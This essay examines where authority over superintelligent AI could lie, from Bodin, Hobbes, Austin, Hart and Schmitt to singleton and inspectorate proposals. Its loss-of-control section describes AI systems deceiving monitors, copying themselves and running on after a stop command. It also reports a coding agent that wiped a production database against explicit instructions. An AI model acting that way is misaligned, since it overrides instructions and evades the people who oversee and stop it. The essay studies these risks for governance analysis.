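# Where human authority over superintelligent AI could lie: one institution, many institutions or none

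## What it means to ask where authority over AI lies

Authority over artificial intelligence is the recognised right to make binding decisions about what AI systems may do, who may run them and when they must stop. Today that right belongs mostly to the companies that build the systems and the governments that regulate those companies. Political theorists and AI researchers disagree about where authority could lie once AI systems become far more capable than the people who govern them.

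Suppose a company runs a superintelligent system in data centres in three countries, and its engineers conclude that the system is dangerous and must be stopped tonight. Asking where authority over the system lies means asking who may give the order to stop it and who can make sure that order is carried out.

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Some writers define it more strictly. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a study of legal personality, limits it to machines that surpass human cognition in every domain, and raises the question of who would then be the regulator. No superintelligence exists as of December 2026, so much of the argument is about what people should set up in advance, or could still do, if such a system came to exist.

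### The right to stop a system and the ability to stop it

Several people and institutions could claim a part in the shutdown. The chief executive can instruct the company's staff. A regulator in the company's home country may have statutory power to order a halt, a court may be able to suspend that order, and a head of government may claim emergency powers over both. A technician at each data centre can cut the electricity without asking any of them.

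The regulator claims authority, the right to make decisions that bind others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* uses the philosopher R. P. Wolff's definition of authority, a right to command paired with a right to be obeyed. It contrasts authority with coercive power, one party's ability to make another do what they would otherwise not do. Power in general is the ability to bring about an outcome, with or without a right to do so, and the technician has power over the system without the authority to decide what happens to it.

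Control is the working ability to direct, correct or stop an AI system. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which was produced with guidance from over 100 experts, defines it similarly, as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including by halting it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly, as the ability to set goals and reach them.

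Even the narrower sense covers quite different arrangements. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) sets out four that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguishes. Under explicit control, the system follows orders to the letter. Under implicit control, it interprets them with common sense. Under intention-based control, it works out what the person giving them probably wants. Under delegated control, it acts without waiting for orders, based on its own view of what humans would approve of. Delegated control is awkward for tonight's shutdown because the system itself would be judging whether people would want it to stop. Yampolskiy similarly counts full delegation as a loss of control because the system no longer follows human commands or intentions.

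A body can have the right to stop a system but lack the ability, most simply because its order never reaches the machines. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of the debate on AI sovereignty, says that anyone who claims legal jurisdiction must specify how the law reaches the physical and technical infrastructure. In the review's example, a public body owns a dataset outright but depends on a private company's platform to use it. The regulator in the shutdown case has the same problem on a larger scale if two of the three data centres are abroad.

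A shutdown order may also reach the system and fail to stop it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks what a polity would need before it could give an artificial agent a governing role. One of his conditions is corrigibility, which means that the system cooperates with attempts to correct it or shut it down, even where it has incentives to resist. Rost argues that a legal power of shutdown is not enough on its own, and that the system's design must guarantee it technically. He adds that identifiable human institutions must hold the authority to override the system, and that using it must not require abilities those institutions lack. This last requirement is demanding, because if only another superintelligence could work out how to stop the first one safely, the regulator would have a right it could not use without help from the kind of system it was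 trying to govern.

A third kind of failure concerns the person who holds the office. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes arrangements in which a human has nominal authority over decisions that AI agents actually make. In the worst version, an organisation puts a human expert into the chain mainly to absorb the blame when something goes wrong. That person could formally give or refuse tonight's order, but has no real influence over what follows.

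Someone can also have the ability to control an AI system without the right to do so. A foreign government that broke into one of the data centres and disabled the machines would have shown that it had the power, but its right to do so would remain in dispute. The system itself might be better placed than any minister to judge whether it should keep running, but that would not entitle it to decide. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund, who calls it a fallacy to infer from someone's superior knowledge that they are entitled to rule.

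### Final authority and where it sits

Suppose the regulator gives the order, the company appeals, the court suspends the order, and the legislature restores it with an emergency act. Eventually no further appeal is possible. Sovereignty is this final authority, which no higher authority can overrule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives its core historical meaning as supreme authority within a territory. Because sovereignty is territorial, each of the three countries has its own chain of appeals with its own end, and an order that is final in one country may have no legal force in another. Each country also has external sovereignty, which means that outsiders may not interfere in how it governs. No authority stands above the three, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy.

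An authority can be supreme within a limited scope. Many member states of the European Union are sovereign over their defence but share decisions on currency and trade with EU authorities. Similarly, a body could hold final authority over superintelligent AI and nothing else. Proposing such a body is more modest than proposing a world government, though how long its remit would stay narrow is a separate question.

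Governments and companies also speak of "sovereign AI" in a national sense. *Sovereign AI* (2025) examines how far a country can run and shape AI on its own terms while it depends on chips, data and expertise from elsewhere. A country could run and shape AI entirely on its own terms without having settled who may shut down a superintelligent system on its soil.

The locus of authority is the identifiable body, office or procedure through which someone exercises it. A locus need not be one person or one building. In *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution*, first published in 1885, the English jurist Dicey located British sovereignty in Parliament, by which he meant the King, the House of Lords and the House of Commons acting together. These three bodies formed one locus because they made the law jointly.

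An architectural locus is one that designers build into institutions or technical controls, such as an agency with power to order a shutdown or a switch that needs two officials' keys. Divided authority is final authority that several bodies share, with none able to overrule all the others. Unlocated authority is said to belong to a people or to humanity, although no body or procedure exercises it. The opposite extreme from both divided and unlocated authority is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level.

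Any authority over AI can be captured, meaning taken over by a small group or by the AI it should be governing. Capture can be open or covert. A covertly captured regulator would keep its offices, its statute and its recognised right to order a shutdown, but it would not use that right.

### Three senses of sovereignty

Writers on constitutions use "sovereignty" to mean at least three things, and much apparent disagreement about AI comes from confusing them.

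Legal sovereignty concerns who may make final law. In Dicey's classic definition, Parliament has "the right to make or unmake any law whatever", and under English law no person or body has a right to set its legislation aside. Political sovereignty concerns whose will prevails in fact. Barnett, in *Parliamentary Sovereignty*, describes political sovereignty as the supreme political authority in a state, and reports that Dicey thought it essential to distinguish the two.

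Before 1911, the House of Lords had more power in law than in practice. By law, no bill could become an act without the Lords' consent. But as Dicey recounts, the Lords had accepted since at least 1832 that they ought to pass any bill that the nation deliberately wanted, and he doubted whether their veto had ever delayed such a bill for as much as two years. In 1914 he also raised the possibility that Parliament had, in fact if not in theory, stopped exercising its supreme legislative power in some of the countries that it was legally entitled to govern.

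Popular sovereignty concerns the source of a government's right to rule. *Sovereignty* (Ford, 1998) attributes to Rousseau and Austin the view that sovereignty lies in the people, to whom officials are ultimately accountable. This sense of sovereignty does not specify who gives orders at a given time.

In the shutdown case, the three kinds of sovereignty can lie in different places. The legislature may have passed a valid act that requires the system to stop (legal sovereignty). The ministry that has to carry it out may depend on the system and quietly decline, so that the ministry's will prevails (political sovereignty). Both will claim to act for the people (popular sovereignty). Someone who says that "the people remain sovereign over AI" could mean any of the three, and each claim needs different evidence.

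### Active and passive loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" to mean scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It distinguishes active from passive loss of control.

In active loss of control, AI systems act to undermine human oversight. For example, engineers might send a stop command and their monitoring tools might show that it worked, while copies of the system keep running on rented machines elsewhere. This would require three things. The system would need capabilities such as deceiving its monitors, carrying out long plans and copying itself to new hardware. It would need a propensity to use them against its overseers, either because its goals conflict with theirs or because someone told it to. And people would have to deploy it where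 it had the access and opportunity to do so. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes another route, in which humans deliberately release a highly autonomous system.

In passive loss of control, people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Nobody sends the stop command, because hospitals, banks and the power grid run on the system's decisions, and the ministers' only analysis of the engineers' warning comes from the system itself. According to Uuk and colleagues, this could happen when competition and trust lead people to hand over important decisions, which then become too complex or opaque for anyone to check. A small version of this can happen in a single office. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that overseers who receive too many approval requests may start approving them by habit. When the process spreads across an economy and a state, it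 resembles what Kulveit and colleagues (2025) call gradual disempowerment.

Active loss of control can leave every law and office unchanged while stopping orders from having their intended effect. In passive loss, the off switch may still work, but people have lost the knowledge or willingness they need to decide when to use it.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature for *The Loss of Control Playbook* and found no consensus on what "loss of control" means, so what counts as a case depends on the definition used. Some authors think only a superintelligence could cause it, while others think any sufficiently capable machine could. Some write about losing oversight rather than control. They also disagree on whether people could recover from it.

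The clearest contrast is between two definitions that both came out of long consultations. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report*, in the 2025 edition that Stix and colleagues examined, required that there be no clear path to regaining control. A coding agent had recently wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. By their reading this would fall under the Code's definition and outside the report's, since regaining control was simple. Their own proposal is to speak of degrees, according to how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt:

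- Deviation causes some harm and is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

If the company in the shutdown case failed to stop its system one night but succeeded the next day, the episode could fit the Code's definition but probably not the report's.

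Newer definitions have not closed the gap. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (November 2026) describes systems that operate outside effective "human or automated control". Because this wording includes "automated" control, a superintelligent system that a second AI reliably restrained would still be under control, even if no human had any say over either system.

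### How much of the question is conditional

Evidence about present systems bears only indirectly on superintelligence. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that the AI systems then available showed early signs of the capabilities needed for loss of control, but at levels too low to enable it. By August *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* was citing early signs that highly autonomous, goal-directed systems were an imminent concern. It gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos as an example of a system that researchers should monitor continuously because of its skill in cyberattack.

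Uuk and colleagues reviewed the experiments more sceptically. They rated 19 studies on eight properties, including strategic deception and autonomous replication, and concluded that the evidence made loss of control "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. Many of the experiments took place in artificial settings that may not resemble real use, and the systems dated from mid-2025 or earlier. The review excluded passive loss of control, so its result has little bearing on this slower route.

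No superintelligent system exists to test. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) adapt a hazard analysis method from safety engineering to AI, and they concede that there can be no current evidence on whether it would work for a superintelligent system. The same limit applies to any claim that a given institution could stop such a system in time. But some questions in the dispute do not have to wait for the technology. For example, political theorists were arguing long before computers about whether a people can be sovereign when no body exercises its sovereignty.

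### Four answers

Some people would give final authority over superintelligence to one identifiable institution, either within a state or above all states. They argue that someone must have the final say in a dispute over a shutdown.

Defenders of divided authority think several bodies can share the final say, with none able to overrule all the others. In the shutdown case, the regulator, the courts and the three host governments might each control part of the decision and check the other bodies.

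Others hold that a people, or humanity as a whole, can remain sovereign even if no institution or procedure holds that sovereignty. Institutions may act in the people's name, but if those institutions fail or disappear, the people keep the right to decide.

Some writers on loss of control argue that humans have already lost authority over a superintelligent AI if nobody can give it an order now and have it carried out, even if people still claim the right to control it.

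## The argument that sovereignty must have one identifiable holder

The view that someone must have the final say took its classic form during two civil wars. Jean Bodin published *Six Books of the Commonwealth* in 1576, fourteen years into a series of wars between French Catholics and Protestants that lasted three decades. Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, after the English king and Parliament had gone to war over which of them commanded the armed forces. Both men thought that peace required everyone to know whose decision was final, but did not require everyone to agree. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Bodin*, Bodin believed that different religions could coexist in a state whose ruler had absolute and indivisible power.

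In 1832 the English legal theorist John Austin turned the same view into an analysis of what law is. The German jurist Carl Schmitt reached a similar conclusion in 1922 by reasoning from what happens in emergencies.

### What makes someone sovereign

Bodin defines sovereignty as absolute and perpetual power. By "perpetual" he means that nobody else can take the power back or set a date for its return. A Roman dictator could command everyone in the city, but only for a fixed term, so Bodin counts him as an agent of those who remained sovereign while he governed. Hobbes compares a people in this position to a monarch who is asleep. By "absolute" Bodin means that the sovereign makes law for everyone without needing anyone's consent. A prince who needs a superior's consent is a subject, and one who needs the consent of his nobles or people is not the sovereign. Bodin thinks this lawmaking power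 contains all the others, including the powers to declare war, appoint high officers, tax, coin money and hear the last appeal.

Bodin distinguishes three kinds of state by who holds sovereignty: one person in a monarchy, a minority in an aristocracy and the whole people in a democracy. Hobbes has the same three. In chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, he describes how a crowd of individuals could create a sovereign. Each promises all the others to treat the decisions of one man or one assembly as his own. Hobbes thinks that without such a promise they would quarrel about how to use their strength, even when a common enemy attacked them.

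In *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined*, Austin replaced the promise with a test that an observer could apply. He held that laws are commands, and he defined a command as a wish backed by the power and intention to harm anyone who ignores it. These commands ultimately come from the sovereign, the determinate person or body that most of the society habitually obeys and that does not habitually obey anyone else.

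Austin admits that this test is vague, since he cannot say how many people must obey, or how often, before their obedience counts as a habit. He thinks England had split into two independent societies at the height of the war between Charles I and Parliament, but he cannot say when they became one again. He has the same trouble dating Mexico's break from Spain. His test works well in settled times but gives no clear answer during upheavals, when people most need to know who is sovereign.

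### Why nobody could divide the powers

Bodin considers a state that divides sovereignty among three holders, and argues that no such state has ever existed or could exist. In it, the people appoint officials, control spending and grant pardons; the nobles make laws, levy taxes and decide on war and peace; and a supreme magistrate receives everyone's oath of loyalty and hears final appeals. The nobles could pass a law forbidding anyone to swear the oath without their permission, and the magistrate could order everyone who had sworn it to stop obeying the nobles. With nobody to judge between them, only fighting could settle which side had the final authority. He cites Denmark as evidence, which he says had known no secure peace since its king had to share power with the nobility.

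Ancient writers had described Rome as a mixed government, with consuls as its monarchs, the Senate as its aristocracy and the assemblies as its democracy. Bodin answers that the consuls could not make law or declare war, and that the Senate's decisions had no force unless the people confirmed them or the tribunes assented. He concludes that Rome was a democracy whose officials held their powers in trust. By the same reasoning, he classes Venice as an aristocracy. In each case he identifies the sovereign as whoever could take back the officials' powers. This is a good way to find a single holder where there is one, but it assumes that somebody can recall every power, which a defender of mixed government would deny. A Cambridge anthology's editors, introducing an extract from Bodin, call his conclusion about indivisibility "erroneous".

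In chapter 18 of *Leviathan* (Renascence Editions), Hobbes argues that the sovereign's powers belong together because each is useless without the others. A sovereign who gives away the army keeps the courts in vain, because nobody will carry out their judgments. If he keeps the army but gives away the power to raise money, he cannot pay the soldiers. If he gives up control over what preachers teach, fear of spirits will drive his subjects to rebel.

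Hobbes's main example was England's "mixed monarchy", in which an assembly controlled the money, one man commanded the army, and laws needed the consent of both and of a third body. Hobbes calls this three factions and not one commonwealth. He compares it to a man he had seen with another man growing out of his side, with his own head, arms and stomach, and adds that the comparison would have been exact if a third man had been growing out of him too.

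Hobbes argues that England would never have fallen into civil war if most of its people had not believed that sovereign powers were divided between King, Lords and Commons. But the war can be explained equally well by disagreement between King and Parliament over where the boundary between their powers lay. People might live peacefully with a boundary that they all accept, and federal states, which divide lawmaking by agreement, are an obvious test of this. Hobbes's strongest point is that when the body that pays the army and the body that commands it can each ruin the other, any disagreement between them is dangerous, however clearly a constitution separates their roles.

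### Why the law could not limit the sovereign

All three writers also deny that ordinary law can restrain the sovereign. Bodin reasons that a person cannot bind himself in a matter that depends on his own will, so a prince can always change his own laws. In Bodin's view, the prince must still obey the laws of God and nature and keep his just agreements with his subjects, and he may not seize their property at will.

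Hobbes argues that if the sovereign held power on conditions, some subjects would claim he had broken them and he would deny it. With no judge to decide, the dispute "returns therefore to the sword". In chapter 29 he argues that setting up a judge would not help, because whoever can judge and punish the sovereign is a new sovereign, who would need a third to punish him, "and so continually without end".

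Austin gives the argument in its most abstract form. A sovereign under a legal duty would have a superior who imposed the duty, and would therefore be both sovereign and not sovereign. If the superior were also subject to legal limits, there would have to be a series of rulers "ascending to infinity", which he calls impossible and absurd. He concludes that supreme power limited by law is a "flat contradiction in terms". For example, the treaty that united England and Scotland declared that Parliament should never abolish the two national churches. Austin thinks that abolishing them might be immoral, irreligious or unconstitutional, but that nobody could sensibly call it illegal.

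Many people would see this lack of limits as a reason to refuse any such ruler. Hobbes replies that the worst that subjects suffer under any government is hardly noticeable next to the miseries of civil war. That is a claim about consequences, and someone could accept all his reasoning about judges and still disagree that civil war is worse than a ruler without limits.

Bodin and Austin both had trouble with the law of succession. In France, the Salic law determined who became king, though the king had not made it. It barred the crown from passing to a woman or through the female line. Bodin says that the king cannot alter this rule because his own claim to the throne rests on it. Austin says that a French king who left the throne to his daughter would have acted unconstitutionally but not illegally, since only public sentiment protected the rule.

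### The regress in steps

What the three writers share is a regress argument, meaning one that rules out a position by showing that it would need an endless series. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. People who live under a common government will have disputes, including disputes about what the government may do.
2. If they are not to fight, each dispute needs a judge whose ruling both sides must accept.
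3. The losing side can dispute whether the judge had the authority to rule.
4. This new dispute needs a higher judge, whose authority someone can dispute in turn.
5. A chain of judges that never ended would settle nothing.
6. The chain must therefore end in someone whose authority nobody has the right to judge.
7. That person or assembly is the sovereign, and the law cannot limit it.

Even if every chain of judges ends in a person or an assembly, they need not all end in the same one. One court could have the last word on taxes and another on marriage. The argument shows at most that every dispute has some final judge, which is a weaker claim than its conclusion that a single judge is final in every dispute.

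Bodin's imaginary state suggests a reply. Suppose the tax court and the marriage court both claim a case about the taxation of married couples. Somebody must decide which court hears it, and whoever decides seems to stand above both. This is the most persuasive form of the regress, because any system with several final judges can have disputes about where each one's authority ends.

But a sovereign that only settled boundaries between courts would not need to make law, raise taxes or command soldiers. To conclude that one holder must have every power, Hobbes has to add his claim that the powers are useless apart, so that a court's judgments have no effect if it has no soldiers. The regress argument cannot show whether people with soldiers would obey a court that has none, because that depends on how people behave.

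### Habits and rules

H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford, made the best-known attack on Austin's version in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He imagines a country that a king called Rex has ruled for so long that everyone habitually obeys him. Rex dies, and his son Rex II gives his first order. Nobody has a habit of obeying Rex II yet, so by Austin's test he is not sovereign and his order is not law. In any settled monarchy, though, the new king's first order is law, because people already accept a rule about who succeeds.

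Hart thinks Austin missed the difference between a habit and a rule. If most people go to the cinema on Saturdays, that is a habit, and those who stay at home do nothing wrong. When people accept a rule, they treat it as a standard, criticise those who break it and cite it as a reason for what they do. A rule can also cover new officeholders from their first day, whereas a habit of obeying one man gives nobody a reason to obey his son.

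Old laws raise a similar difficulty. In 1944 an English court convicted a woman under the Witchcraft Act of 1735, although nobody alive had ever habitually obeyed the Parliament that passed it. Bodin had already addressed this problem by holding that a prince's laws lapse at his death unless his successor confirms them, at least tacitly. But a ruler who has never heard of a statute can hardly have tacitly ordered anyone to obey it. Hart offers a simpler explanation, that courts enforce an old statute because those who passed it had the authority to do so under a rule that courts still accept.

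Hart also denies that a legal limit on a lawmaker has to be a duty. English law requires two witnesses to a will. Someone whose will has only one witness has broken no duty and faces no punishment, but the will has no effect. A constitution can limit a legislature in the same way. If the legislature passes an act outside its powers, the act is void and the courts refuse to apply it. Nobody has commanded the legislature to do anything, so it can have limited powers without having a superior, which removes Austin's contradiction.

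Austin could answer that in a country with a limited legislature, the real sovereign is the electorate. He did think that the electors of the House of Commons, rather than its members, held a share of British sovereignty. Hart replies that in a democracy this would mean that most of the society habitually obeys itself. To make sense of that, one would have to distinguish what citizens do as voters from what they do as private people, which is possible only with rules about elections. People must therefore accept those rules before the electorate can act as a sovereign.

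A defender of Austin can reply that he acknowledged such rules, but called them "positive morality" and said that opinion enforced them. This keeps his definition of law intact, but it weakens the case for a sovereign person or body as the foundation of everything else, since people's acceptance of a rule now explains why that person or body is sovereign.

### A chain that ends in a rule

Hart replaces the sovereign with what he calls a rule of recognition, the rule by which a country's officials identify its law. In Britain the rule is roughly that whatever the monarch in Parliament enacts is law. A local by-law, for example, might be valid because a minister's order authorised it. The order is valid because a statute gave the minister the power to make it, and the statute is valid because Parliament enacted it. No further law explains why Parliament's enactments count as law, only the fact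 that judges, officials and most citizens treat them as law. Hart says that it makes no sense to ask whether the rule of recognition is itself valid, just as it made no sense to ask whether the metal bar in Paris that defined the metre was the correct length.

So Austin was right that the chain must end, but it can end in a practice that many people share, and all of them can be subject to the law.

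Hobbes would have asked who interprets Hart's rule of recognition. Two officials can agree that Parliament's enactments are law but disagree about whether Parliament may limit later Parliaments. Hart concedes that the rule is uncertain in some cases. When a court settles an uncertain question about its own powers, he says, its authority to do so may come only afterwards, from people accepting the result. Hobbes could fairly object that the answer then depends only on who prevails.

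Yet Hobbes's sovereign depends on acceptance too. In chapter 30 he says that the sovereign's essential rights "cannot be maintained by any civil law or terror of legal punishment". He argues that people who do not already think rebellion wrong will treat punishment as an act of war and resist it when they feel strong enough. He therefore wants the sovereign to set aside days for teaching everyone why they should obey. If shared belief makes a sovereign's word final, it could presumably do the same for a court's jurisdiction or a voting procedure.

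In the 1950s, South African officials disagreed about the ultimate rule itself. The government wanted to remove voters whom it classed as Coloured from the common electoral roll in the Cape. Parliament passed the measure by a simple majority, although the constitution required two thirds of both houses sitting together. The country's highest court declared the measure void. Parliament then set up a "High Court of Parliament", made up of its own members, which reversed the ruling, and the ordinary courts declared that it was not a court. Hart observes that the exchange could have gone on indefinitely, but it ended when the government gave way. The government later enlarged the Senate until it had its two thirds, and removed the voters in 1956.

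The quarrel between Parliament and the courts ended without a fight, though Hobbes would have expected one because they had no common judge. No rule had guaranteed a peaceful outcome. The quarrel ended peacefully because the government chose to look for a method that the courts would accept, and the people who lost their votes had little reason to welcome the result.

### What is left of the regress

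The regress does show that disputes about authority must be able to end. If people set up a government with no way to settle who may decide what, they leave the matter to whoever is strongest. The method must be one that the losers will usually accept, and it helps if they know it before the dispute begins.

Several bodies could together meet this requirement, each with the last word on some matters, as long as people also accept some way of settling where one body's authority stops. Having the last word also does not imply unlimited power. Hart compares a final court to the official scorer in a game. The players must accept the scorer's rulings, even mistaken ones, but the scorer is still supposed to apply the scoring rule, and everyone can tell a scorer who makes occasional mistakes from one who ignores the rule altogether.

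A single supreme body has a practical advantage because it leaves fewer boundaries to quarrel over, but it does not remove them all. If that body is an assembly, people can dispute who its members are, whether enough of them were present and how they voted. The assembly cannot settle these questions by vote until people agree on what counts as its vote. A monarchy avoids this difficulty while the monarch is alive, but it needs a rule of succession when he dies.

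### Who decides in an emergency

Carl Schmitt's *Political Theology* (1922) begins: "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." The exception is an emergency so severe that keeping to the ordinary law might destroy the state. Schmitt argues that legal rules presuppose normal conditions, and that nobody can list in advance all the facts that would amount to an extreme emergency or all the measures it might require. A constitution can at most name who may act. Someone must then decide whether the emergency exists and what to do about it. That person decides, in effect, whether the rest of the law applies, and Schmitt calls that person sovereign, whatever the constitution says about sovereignty in normal times.

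Bodin had come close to this view when he wrote that a prince may, without his subjects' consent, set aside laws he has sworn to keep if they no longer satisfy justice. Generation Online's *Jean Bodin on Sovereignty* suggests that this exemption from the law was secondary in Bodin's theory and became central in later ones, especially Schmitt's.

Schmitt could accept nearly everything in Hart. Officials can use a rule of recognition to identify valid laws, but not to decide whether to suspend those laws immediately because an army is approaching the capital. Later acceptance of a decision cannot guide the person who has to make it. South Africa's courts and Parliament could contradict each other for months because nobody needed an immediate answer.

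Article 48 of Germany's Weimar constitution allowed the president to take emergency measures and the Reichstag, the elected parliament, to revoke them. Schmitt saw this as a typical liberal attempt to avoid the question of sovereignty by dividing the decision. The arrangement was tested in July 1930, when the Reichstag revoked an emergency decree on the public finances. President Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag and issued the decree again.

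Hindenburg's decision prevailed over a constitutional check, which seems to support Schmitt, but he prevailed by using another power that the same constitution gave him, the power to dissolve parliament. If the constitution had barred him from dissolving a parliament that had just revoked a decree, he would have had to give way or break the law openly, and he could not have been sure that officials and soldiers would follow him. The episode is good evidence against one badly designed check, but it does not show that no check could have worked.

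The argument also gives only limited support to a single permanent sovereign. It shows that somebody will decide in an emergency, but not that the same person will decide every time or that anyone could identify that person beforehand. A president might decide in one crisis and a general in the next. If the only test is whose decision prevailed, the argument can show who had power but not who had authority. Schmitt did not separate the two. He joined the Nazi party in 1933, and in 1934, after Hitler had ordered the killing of political rivals without trial, Schmitt published an article defending the killings as a higher form of justice.

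Emergency powers can be limited even when nobody can foresee the emergency. The Roman republic traditionally gave a dictator six months at most, a limit that could be set without predicting what he would have to do. In Britain, as Dicey described, an official who broke the law to deal with a crisis could ask Parliament afterwards for an act of indemnity, which Parliament could refuse. A constitution can also let one body declare an emergency and another use the emergency powers, though this slows the response somewhat.

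Schmitt's best reply is that such limits hold only if someone can still enforce them when the emergency is over. Julius Caesar had himself made dictator for life, and no Roman institution could make him give up the office. A state needs someone who can act before ordinary debate has finished, and no legal text can fully settle in advance when that person should act. Whether that person is a sovereign or a temporary official depends on whether the courts, the legislature and the army can still refuse him while he is acting.

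## The case for one institution with final authority over superintelligence

Bodin and Hobbes wanted one supreme ruler in each country, and neither thought the countries needed a ruler above them. Hobbes compared kings to gladiators with their weapons pointed at each other, but he thought their subjects could still live and work tolerably well. Advocates of a single authority over superintelligence doubt this would remain true. If a company in one country lost control of a superintelligent system, people in every country could die, and most of their governments would have had no right to stop the company.

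### What a singleton is

The most general version of a single world authority is the singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a world order with one agency at the top, whose main powers are to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy and to control major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. The definition concerns power, not authority, so a world dictatorship and a democratic world republic both count. A friendly superintelligent machine would count too, if nobody could threaten it or thwart its plans. It might enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise go almost unnoticed.

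Two of Bostrom's examples of a singleton have no governing body. In one, all advanced cultures come to share the same basic values, and he counts those values and everyone who holds them as a single agency. In the other, a moral code spreads because it requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough people follow the code and can check who else does, outsiders have a selfish reason to join. If the code is detailed enough to coordinate what the whole world does, the result is a singleton.

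Bostrom's case for a singleton therefore needs a further argument before it supports an institution. Under a code for AI, for example, chip makers might refuse to supply anyone who trains a system above an agreed size. This would work as long as everyone could tell who had broken the code. But if an American company and a Chinese company accused each other, the chip makers would have to take sides, and some would punish the wrong company. A body whose findings they all accepted would solve the problem. This is Hobbes's argument for a judge, but this judge would not need soldiers to enforce its findings if the chip makers acted on them.

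A body with final authority only over superintelligence would not be a singleton, because it could not set taxes or move borders. If it also ran the world's only superintelligent system, it might soon be able to do both.

### Why separate governments might fail

Bostrom wants a good singleton mainly because it could solve global coordination problems. His examples are arms races, a colonisation race that would burn up space's resources, and evolutionary competition that leads to outcomes nobody wants. He also worries that one state or small group might gain a decisive technology, such as superintelligence, and use it to harm or dispossess everyone else.

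Suppose two AI developers would both rather slow down together than race. Each still does better by racing, because it pulls ahead if the other slows down and avoids falling behind if the other doesn't. As a result, both race. Promising each other to slow down does not help, because each would gain by breaking the promise. They need someone who can detect a broken promise and impose a penalty larger than the gain from breaking it.

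OpenAI described its own position in similar terms in November 2026. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had enough safeguards. Altman and Brockman argued that without shared rules cautious companies would fall behind, and said that OpenAI's own pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost". But they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. If the competition is as strong as they describe, a limit without checks or penalties is unlikely to last.

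The risk that someone loses control of a superintelligent system grows with the number of developers, even if they are not racing. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer has a 5% chance of losing control of its system, independently of the others. With ten developers, the chance that at least one loses control is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Strict rules in nine countries would not protect the people there from a reckless developer in the tenth. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that developers can also get around a local ban by moving, so he treats any ban on superintelligence as a matter for international agreement.

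To end a race, an authority needs power only over the developers in it, perhaps a handful of companies in two countries. It needs wider power to keep the number of developers down, because it has to cover every country where someone could build superintelligent AI.

### An inspectorate

*Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman, Brockman and their OpenAI colleague Ilya Sutskever, contains an early proposal for an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The inspectorate would have authority over every project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, limit how widely they deployed a system, and set the level of security they had to maintain. Tracking computing power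 and electricity would help it find large projects. Weaker systems would need no licences or audits, and each country would still decide matters such as what an AI may say.

They thought companies could start by following such rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then make them compulsory. They did not say which countries would belong to the final authority, how those countries would vote or what would happen to a developer who refused an inspection. They believed people around the world should decide the limits for AI systems democratically, but admitted they did not yet know how to design a process for this.

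The IAEA's own enforcement powers are weak. Its board of governors can find that a country has broken its obligations and report it to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a penalty. In 1992 the agency's inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium, and the board reported the country the following year. The Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions at the time. A deal with the United States froze the main plant for some years, but North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

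A similar inspectorate for AI could discover that a system was dangerous but would depend on governments to act. Waiting for them might be tolerable if a dangerous project took years to finish, but the inspectorate would be of little use to engineers who had concluded that a running system must be stopped immediately.

### Altman's three scenarios

In October 2026 Altman told OpenAI's employees about three ways in which the race to superintelligence might end, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI, Including One Where a Single Firm*, published on 19 October. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* summarises the report, which relied on people familiar with the meeting:

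- **An inspectorate.** An international body like the IAEA would audit the leading companies' systems before release. Altman reportedly favoured this.
- **The "Demis plan".** The main AI laboratories would merge or work through one international consortium, which would supply its models to member countries. Altman named it after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had suggested an AI version of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.
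- **The "Eliezer plan".** One developer would build an AI that improves itself, gain overwhelming economic power and use it to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI systems run on. Altman named it after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and called it "terrible".

Correio do Estado, a Brazilian newspaper, explains that melting could mean cutting rivals off from computing power rather than literal melting. Yudkowsky himself has campaigned for governments to halt this work by international agreement, so the name does not describe his position well. According to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026), OpenAI planned to decide within a year which of the three it would formally support.

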